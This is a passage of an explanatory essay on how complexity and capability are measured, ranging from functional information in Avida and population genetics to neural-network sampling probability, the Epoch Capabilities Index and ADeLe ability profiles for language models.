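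The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch criticized the proposal in a 2025 paper, quoted at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He objected that Wong and colleagues had supplied no usable definitions of function and information, no method and no data. He also argued that most growth in the complexity of genomes and cells is not an adaptation. In small populations, chance often outweighs selection, so slightly harmful complications such as surplus gene copies can accumulate. Eukaryotic cells have more elaborate machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but they do not make proteins faster or more accurately.

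This last objection is stronger against structural measures than against functional information, which would not rise just because the machinery became more elaborate. But it does undermine using visible complexity as evidence for the law.

Meredith Root-Bernstein raised a different problem, that simple organisms remain extremely common. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that the law allows for this, and that bacteria look simpler than they are because biologists tend to view each cell in isolation. They also wrote that the functional information of life on Earth as a whole has "clearly increased", but gave no figure.

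### Evolving functions in Avida

In Avida, researchers can also watch functions evolve and count them. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the rest were filler. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and each new program replaced an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster took over.

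A program could speed up its copying by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Each function multiplied the program's energy supply, by two for the easiest and by 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The only logic instruction available was "not-and", and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

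The results depended heavily on the rewards for simpler functions:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---:|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the failure in the third row could not. The populations in the third row tested more different programs on average than those in the first, so testing too few programs does not explain their failure.

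EQU therefore required some simpler functions to evolve first, but no particular one. Just before EQU appeared, the parent programs could perform between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one parent. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations, the program that first performed EQU lost at least one function that its parent had.

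These experiments show that functional information measures how rare a performance is, but not how easily evolution can reach it. The fraction of possible programs that can perform EQU does not depend on which functions earn energy, so EQU has the same functional information in every row of the table. Yet EQU evolved in almost half of the populations under one set of rewards and in none under another.

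Avida also gives a reliable count of functions, which McShea could not get for the cat and the clam, but only because the researchers wrote the list. The count ignores anything else a program does, and it cannot exceed nine. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the most common program at the end could perform all nine.

### Evolutionary activity

In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed statistics of evolutionary activity, which need no list of functions because they use persistence as a sign that a trait is useful. A researcher chooses a type of component, such as genes, traits or families of species, and gives each component a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time the component survives. The sum of the counters is the total activity, and the rate at which new components reach a high count shows how fast useful novelties are arriving.

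Components can also last through luck. Bedau and Packard's approach therefore compares the system with a "neutral shadow", a copy in which births, deaths and mutations occur at the same rates but chance decides which individuals survive. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

Bedau, Emily Snyder and Packard used these statistics in 1998 to sort evolving systems into those with no adaptive activity, those with bounded activity, and those whose activity keeps growing. They put the fossil record in the last group, but not the artificial system they tested. Wong and colleagues cite this work when they call life perhaps the only known evolving system that is truly open-ended.

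These statistics can be calculated for very different systems, but they do not measure what any single organism can do. One trait that lasts 1,000 generations adds as much to the total as ten traits that last 100 generations each. A trait can also persist because the environment never changes. The total also depends on whether the researcher counts genes, traits or families.

### Independent traits under selection

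A method from population genetics estimates how many traits matter to an organism without identifying any of them. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, define an organism's complexity as the number of genetically independent traits that contribute to its fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing. Two traits are independent if some mutation can change one without changing the other. This definition offers an answer, testable in principle by experiment, to McShea's question about where one function ends and another begins.

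The method relies on the fact that small populations lose fitness by chance. Mutations constantly push traits away from their best values. Selection removes most of this damage in a large population, but in a small one, slightly harmful mutations often spread by chance. The more traits an organism must maintain, the more fitness a small population loses.

Tenaillon and colleagues describe this with a model in which each trait is one dimension of a space and fitness falls with distance from a single best point. If fitness falls exponentially, the average fitness that a population eventually settles at, as a fraction of the maximum, is

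w = (1 − 1/(2N − 1))ⁿ,

where N is the effective population size and n the number of independent traits. With N at 50, an organism with 10 traits keeps about 90% of its maximum fitness, and one with 45 traits keeps about 63%. With N at 500, the figures are 99% and 96%. A researcher who measures fitness at several population sizes can therefore work back to n.

They did this for two viruses. For ΦX174, which infects bacteria, they bred populations of five different sizes and estimated 45 traits, with a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 49. For vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, they used published data and estimated 10 traits, with an interval of 8 to 12. ΦX174 has 11 genes to the other's five and interacts with many more molecules in its host, but its genome is about half as long, so genome length would have ranked the two viruses in the wrong order.

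The narrow intervals assume that the model is right. A method by Martin and Lenormand, based on the effects of individual mutations, gave estimates of about one trait for vesicular stomatitis virus, 0.21 for the bacterium *E. coli*, and only two or three for fruit flies and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Tenaillon and colleagues argue that this method fails if mutations affect only some groups of traits, and that its data are hard to compare across species. Even so, the two methods' estimates for the same virus differ by a factor of about ten.

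The number also depends on the organism's environment. The ability to digest lactose counts only if lactose is sometimes present. An animal could thus score lower in a laboratory than in the wild without losing any ability. Applying the method to cats would mean breeding many small populations until their fitness stopped changing, which is practical for viruses but not for mammals.

### Paths through a life

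*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez, 2025) proposes measuring the complexity of the strategies by which organisms survive and reproduce. A salmon that breeds once and dies has a simple strategy. The jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* has a more complex one, because it can reproduce sexually or asexually and can return from its mature stage to an immature one.

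They define complexity by the number of paths that individuals can take through life and by how evenly those paths contribute to fitness. Ecologists can already estimate each path's relative contribution, Lᵢ, from data on survival, growth and reproduction, and the contributions add up to one. Veit and colleagues combine them into a measure called loop entropy:

H = −(Σ Lᵢ log Lᵢ) / n,

where n is the number of paths. With logarithms to base 2, two equally important paths give 0.5. If one path contributes 90% and the other 10%, the result falls to about 0.23, as intended.

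However, the formula does not treat the number of paths as intended. Four equally important paths give 0.5, the same as two, and eight give only 0.375, so a species with more equal paths can score as less complex. This happens because the formula divides by n. Without that division, two, four and eight equal paths would give 1, 2 and 3.

Veit and colleagues have not yet applied the measure to data, though large databases of animal and plant populations are available for this. They also distinguish it from functional complexity. The measure describes the routes to one goal, reproduction, and not the range of things an animal can do along the way, so a cat would not necessarily score higher than a clam.

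### How rare is a trained neural network?

An AI version of functional information would need a set of possible configurations, a function and a way to estimate the fraction of configurations that perform it well enough. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each setting of the weights can count as a configuration. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a known distribution, so we would need to estimate what fraction of random draws would perform as well as the trained network.

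The direct way to measure how rare a working network is would be to draw networks at random until one works. Chiang and colleagues (2022) tested a method called Guess & Check, which picks random weights until a network fits its training examples. It works only for very simple tasks, because even ten billion draws would rarely find a network much rarer than one in ten billion, or about 33 bits.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from the trained network. They change its weights in a random direction until its predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, and record the distance. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of nearby weight settings that produce nearly the same behavior. Weighting that volume by the distribution from which initial weights are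 drawn gives the probability of drawing such a network by chance.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. In units of functional information, that is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing the model at the common precision of 32 bits per weight would take only about one billion bits.

The figure is so high partly because the method tends to underestimate the volume. The region of similar networks is long in a few directions and thin in most, so random directions nearly always meet a nearby edge. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by favouring directions in which the weights can change further without much effect, but they do not know how accurate their estimates are. The starting distribution may also raise the figure, because it assigns extremely low probability to weights that training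 has moved far from their usual starting values.

The result also depends on how much difference in behaviour is permitted. For Pythia, halving the permitted difference would add about half a bit per weight, or some 15 million bits in total. Other researchers use this kind of dependence itself as a measure, called the local learning coefficient. If the volume of networks within an error c of the trained one shrinks in proportion to c^λ, then λ is the coefficient, and each halving of c adds λ bits.

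The estimated volume shrank as Pythia trained, so the network's functional information in this sense rose. But the function here is "behave like this particular network", whether or not that behaviour is any good. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with an added incentive to do badly on a set of held-out images. The second generalised worse, but by the end of training it had the smaller volume and therefore more bits, so using these bits to measure capability would have ranked it higher.

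### From weights to capability

To measure capability, an evaluator would have to replace similarity to one network with a standard of performance, such as a score of at least 80% on a mathematics test. As a step in this direction, Scherlis and Belrose suggest comparing behaviour only on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems. The result might indicate how difficult the problems are for the model.

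Even then, the estimate would cover only the surroundings of one trained network, whereas functional information counts every configuration that meets the standard. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has so many such rearrangements that counting them all would lower the total by nearly 3,900 bits, though this is tiny compared with a billion bits. Counting networks that solve the same problems by a different method could lower the total much more, but nobody knows how many there are.

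Comparing models with different designs adds another difficulty, because their sets of possible weights differ. A larger share of the possible weights might solve a problem in a larger network, so the same score could correspond to fewer bits in the larger model. The difference in bits would then reflect the models' designs rather than what they can do.

An evaluator could avoid this by counting possible answers instead of possible weights, though this is an interpretation of functional information, not an established method. A test of ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible answer sheets. A perfect score has 20 bits of functional information, nine or more correct has about 15, and eight or more has about 11. These figures can be calculated exactly and are the same for every model. But they are also the same whether the questions are easy or hard, so they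 measure how far a score exceeds guessing, not how much ability it requires.

### Adding up different functions

Each of these calculations gives the functional information for one chosen function. An RNA strand may have many bits of functional information for binding to GTP and none for anything else. General capability covers many functions, and there is no agreed rule for combining their values.

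Adding the bits works only if the functions are independent. Suppose one configuration in 1,024 can perform the first function and one in 1,024 can perform the second, so each function alone comes to 10 bits. If the two abilities are unrelated, about one configuration in a million can do both, and the total is 20 bits. If the same configurations perform both, the total is 10 bits. If no configuration can do both, the total is undefined.

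Wong and colleagues observe that the fraction of configurations able to perform all of a system's functions shrinks as functions are added, which suggests a possible rule. Using that joint fraction would handle overlaps between functions correctly. But we must first decide which functions to include and how well a system must perform each one, which brings back the difficulties of counting functions. There would also still be no natural way to rank two systems that do different things well, because each would fail the standard set by the other.

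Researchers who needed a total have chosen their own weights. In one of their analyses of Avida, Hazen and colleagues counted the different tasks a program could perform, which makes addition worth as much as the simplest logical operation. Lenski and colleagues gave larger rewards for functions that require more steps. For a community of species, *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* proposes adding up the information in each species, calculated separately, on the view that a greater variety of functions means more information in the whole. All three choices are reasonable for a small artificial world whose rules the researchers know. In a comparison between a cat and a clam, or between two language models, different weights could reverse the ranking.

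## One number from many tests

Adding up different functions requires weights, and functional information does not supply them. Psychologists who wanted a total from many mental tests instead inferred it from the pattern of scores. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, the scores may all reflect one quantity that nobody observes directly, called a latent variable. This method, factor analysis, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) traces it to Charles Spearman's work of 1904.

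The same approach suits language models because those that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those of different kinds.

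Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so benchmark scores correlate strongly when the models span many years. The same benchmarks may still rank two models released in the same month in different orders.

An index can also keep measuring progress after individual tests saturate. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, according to Epoch AI. The first test left little room for improvement, and the second was still too hard to be informative. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on the harder FrontierMath. None of these tests could track progress over the whole period, but results from models tested on more than one of them can link their scales.

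### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, compares the index to chess ratings, which apply to puzzles as well as players.

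The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch starts with only the scores and estimates all three quantities together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 82% on the first and 18% on the second. By the formula, the model is 15 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 15 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 30 points harder. A model that scored 50% on only the first test is therefore 30 points less capable than a model that scored 50% on only the second, even though they have no test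 in common.

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Epoch uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch reports the mean as the model's ECI, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes less noise near the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically stray by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, the method assumes they stray by 6 points when the expected score is 90%.

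The formula depends only on the slope and the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would change no prediction either. Epoch therefore had to choose a scale, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no uncertainty because they were chosen, and the uncertainty interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

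A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its capability. Once it qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores. The calculation does not use release dates, developers' names or the computing power used in training, so it does not build in an upward trend over time.

### A worked example

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last row of the table applies the formula to a model at 174, the highest value as of November 2026.

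| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A model at 174 is 28.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying 28.6 by 0.21 gives about 6, and 1/(1 + exp(−6)) is about 99.8%.

ARC-AGI distinguishes between models close to its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. Between 164 and 174 on the index, the expected score rises from 82% to 91% on WeirdML but only from 98% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a gain that a few errors in the answer key could hide.

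A model at 174 should score above 90% on both benchmarks, so neither would help it qualify for the index. Even with linked benchmarks, someone must keep building harder tests and run enough models on both the old and new ones to connect them.

The newest tests are also the hardest to place on the scale. Until several models do well on a benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in capability barely changes the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

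### Values at the frontier

These are some of the models that set a record when they came out, with their values in the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
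| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, which began with o1-mini in September 2024, and another to the earlier type of model. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other rises by 6. These fits don't show whether the points are equal units of capability.

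Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above GPT-6 Astra's previous record, which it listed as 169. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2, though the two differed on the office tasks in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

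Extending the September line gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points above the line, near the top of that interval. But GPT-6 Astra's value rose three points between the two reports. If the recalculation also raised other recent models, some of Fable 5.2's gap came from changes in the index rather than from progress.

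### How many dimensions the scores have

A single number is a good summary only if models differ mainly in one way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked this by comparing actual scores with those the formula gives. The formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimates came from these same scores, so the check shows how well one number summarises known results but doesn't test its predictions of new ones.

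For a second, more independent check, the paper fitted a line relating the index to time horizon, using about 60% of the models whose time horizons METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Part of this agreement was to be expected, because newer models have both higher index scores and longer time horizons.

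The errors in the first check followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. All its main weights were positive and of similar size, so it amounted to a measure of overall performance.

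The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than those in random data. However, many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled each gap using the scores of similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

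Other studies disagree about the number of dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, which treats benchmarks as test questions and models as the people answering them, found a few separate skills. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes another method of evaluating AI, contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI researchers have no equivalent collection.

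The choice of models also matters. Suppose a model's score on each of ten tests is the sum of its general level and a separate strength or weakness on that test. If the variance of the general level is nine times that of the test-specific part, any two tests have a correlation of 0.9. When ten tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first principal component captures (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation, which here is 91%. Now suppose a researcher includes only recent frontier models, whose general levels vary only as much as the test-specific part. The correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 55%, even though the tests and the way models answer them are the same. The share that a study reports, such as the half that Epoch found, may therefore partly reflect its choice of models.

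### One ability or many improved together

Even a strong general factor does not explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately.

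The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the index beyond its own benchmarks. In the deep world, a model with a higher value should also do better at tasks nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it should do better only where its developer has made a similar effort.

Epoch regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything, though a model might also generalise well from such data. A better test would be whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general factor, but outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for those models.

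Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. In one of them, a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes it has already ruled out. The results correlated with standard benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But when the researchers presented the boxes as images, the ten models' scores ranged from 0 to 1, while people scored near the top. On one image version, GPT-5 scored 0.63, and adding a text description of the same boxes raised its score to 0.99. So a model with a high general score can still fail tasks that people find easy.

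### What the index depends on

The ECI measures how well a model tends to score on the benchmarks that people chose to build and that Epoch AI chose to include. Epoch compares it to an IQ test and looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Each benchmark must give scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which excludes contests that only rate models against each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work.

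McShea's warning about the clam also applies to this kind of index, though he did not consider one. If zoologists gave many species the same tests, the formula would produce one number for each species. They would probably test climbing, hunting and solving mazes. The cat would then get a high value and the clam a very low one, even if the tests missed many of the clam's functions.

Specialised AI models have a similar disadvantage. Epoch warns that they may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. When Lee reported GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166, the model scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but higher in software engineering, at 167.

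The way Epoch divides up the tests also affects the result, because the formula uses a model's average score on each benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, its questions would count twice as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests working with individual answers instead, but these are unavailable for many benchmarks.

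Developers can raise a model's index value by optimising it for well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate how far behind they are. Developers may also report only their best results. To limit this, Epoch runs many tests itself and takes scores from independent leaderboards.

Because Epoch AI estimates all the values together, new results for some models can change the values of others. When the index covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, Epoch scored Llama 2-70B at 116.8 and the smaller but newer Llama 3.1-8B at 115.6. By September 2026, the values were 113.6 and 115.4, so the order had reversed even though neither model had changed. The uncertainty intervals for the two overlap widely. Changing the method can also change the values, and Epoch has replaced the original paper's least-squares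 fit with a Bayesian one.

Two organisations can also apply the same formula to different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, describes a version that Anthropic uses internally, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Anthropic combines these with Epoch's public data, but few results connect the two sets, so a model's value in Anthropic's version may not match its value in Epoch's.

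## A profile of separate abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, and its formula implies that a model with a higher number should do better on every benchmark. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. If the index also gave people a number, the formula would put them and these models in the wrong order on one of the two benchmarks, whichever number was higher.

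A single number also doesn't show which abilities a system lacks. Two models with the same total may fail for different reasons, and someone choosing between them needs to know those reasons. Several groups of researchers therefore report a profile, with a separate score for each ability, though it is difficult to decide which abilities to list.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions, not the models. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions:

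| Type | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences, such as mathematics; applied sciences, such as medicine |
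| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long it would take a competent person |

Each dimension has a written scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three examples at every level. In spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to primary school, level 3 to secondary school and level 5 to postgraduate study.

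The last two dimensions cover difficulty that has little to do with ability. A model may answer a familiar question from memory, which makes it look more able than it is. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder than one sum because there are more chances to make a mistake, although they require no more skill at arithmetic. A 19th measure records how hard the answer is to guess, but it is not a demand.

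The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then worked towards a consensus. The rank correlation between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 across the dimensions. This suggests that people and GPT-4o apply the scales in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the scales capture what makes a question hard for an AI model.

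### From ratings to an ability score

To score a model on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling curve, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − L))).

Here L is the level of demand, k sets how steeply the success rate falls as demand rises, and A is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, but ADeLe takes the difficulty of each question from the written scale, so one model's results are enough to estimate its ability.

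For knowledge of the natural sciences, this procedure kept about 3,800 questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower the average score to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

This makes the scores attractive for tracking growth, because adding new models cannot change existing scores, as it can in the Epoch index. Each level also has a description, so an ability of 4 in the natural sciences means that a model answers about half of the questions that require undergraduate knowledge and are no more demanding in any other respect. Zhou and colleagues also describe the scales as ratio scales. The descriptions alone do not establish this, because they do not show that the step from secondary school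 to undergraduate knowledge equals the step from undergraduate to postgraduate.

The profiles of 15 models showed differences that an average would hide. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is tentative because it is based on only about 300 questions.

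### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

If the 18 dimensions capture what makes questions difficult, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the guessing measure. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a version of Llama trained for the task, and the other used standard numerical representations of the words.

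They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word representations |
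|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The individual questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings did no better than the trained Llama on familiar kinds of question, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. They also gave more accurate probabilities. On unseen benchmarks, their predicted chance of success differed from the actual rate by about 4 percentage points on average, against 12 for the trained Llama. The predictor took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the Llama.

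The predictions were less reliable for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar benchmarks to 0.71 on unseen ones, probably in part because the collection had too few questions that were difficult for o1. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version that *Nature* published in 2026, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 preprint, their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.85 and 0.84 on unseen ones. The 88% may therefore be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct.

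These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictor learned directly from the ratings and never used the ability scores. They also do not show that all 18 dimensions are necessary, since a predictor using only the six most useful ones did about as well.

### What benchmarks actually test

Researchers can also use the ratings to check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of logical reasoning, for example, should include questions at many levels of logical demand and require little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks do not meet both requirements.

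One of them, a set of civil service examination questions, is supposed to test logical reasoning but also draws heavily on most of the other dimensions. A model could fail the questions for lack of knowledge, and its score would look like evidence of poor logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that their scores reveal little about how far a model's ability extends.

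According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether language models can reason. An average of the two scores would depend mainly on how many questions came from each test.

### Where the profiles are weak

ADeLe has no questions above level 5, so a score of 6 is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the model's results, which include a success rate above 50% at level 5. To make the curve come down, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where success is zero, and gave it half of the total weight. Scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that choice. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scale, from 5 to 10 and above, for the questions now at the top level.

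The questions are also all text, and the models answered them without tools. The profiles therefore don't cover vision, robotics or the long tasks that METR sets for AI agents.

A further weakness comes from scoring one dimension at a time. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics, and a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics but only 1 in physics. The model will probably fail because of the physics. But the method counts the question towards the mathematics score, where the demand is higher, and leaves it out of the physics score. The failure therefore lowers the score for the wrong ability. This error is worst for models with very uneven abilities, which a profile should describe best. The method also treats a question at level 5 on one dimension and level 2 on the rest the same as one at level 5 on every dimension, though the second is surely harder.

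### Twenty-one models over time

In 2026, researchers used ADeLe profiles of 21 models to track abilities over time. They combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and, for each group, picked out the models that matched or beat all earlier ones. The scores of these leading models rose roughly linearly in every group except attention. By the end of the series, the best score and the fitted line were above 5 in all ten groups.

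For a human reference, they took 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test for pupils aged 13 and 14, and imagined a pupil who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right, and no others. This is only an approximate stand-in for a pupil at about the top fifth of the class, because a real pupil would miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. Models overtook the imaginary pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible.

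The data included no Claude models, and adding them could only raise the leading scores. The limit at level 5 is more serious, because the latest models have passed it. All the groups rose, so the profiles show much the same long-term trend as a single index would. They are more useful for comparing models of similar age, whose totals may be close even when their strengths differ.

### Four axes from the Epoch data

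ADeLe takes its dimensions from written descriptions. The alternative is to infer them from the scores, as Epoch AI did when it found the second component it called "Claudiness". In September 2026, other researchers extended the Epoch index from one ability to four and treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models.

Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on them. In a standard form of such a model, the expected score is

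g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

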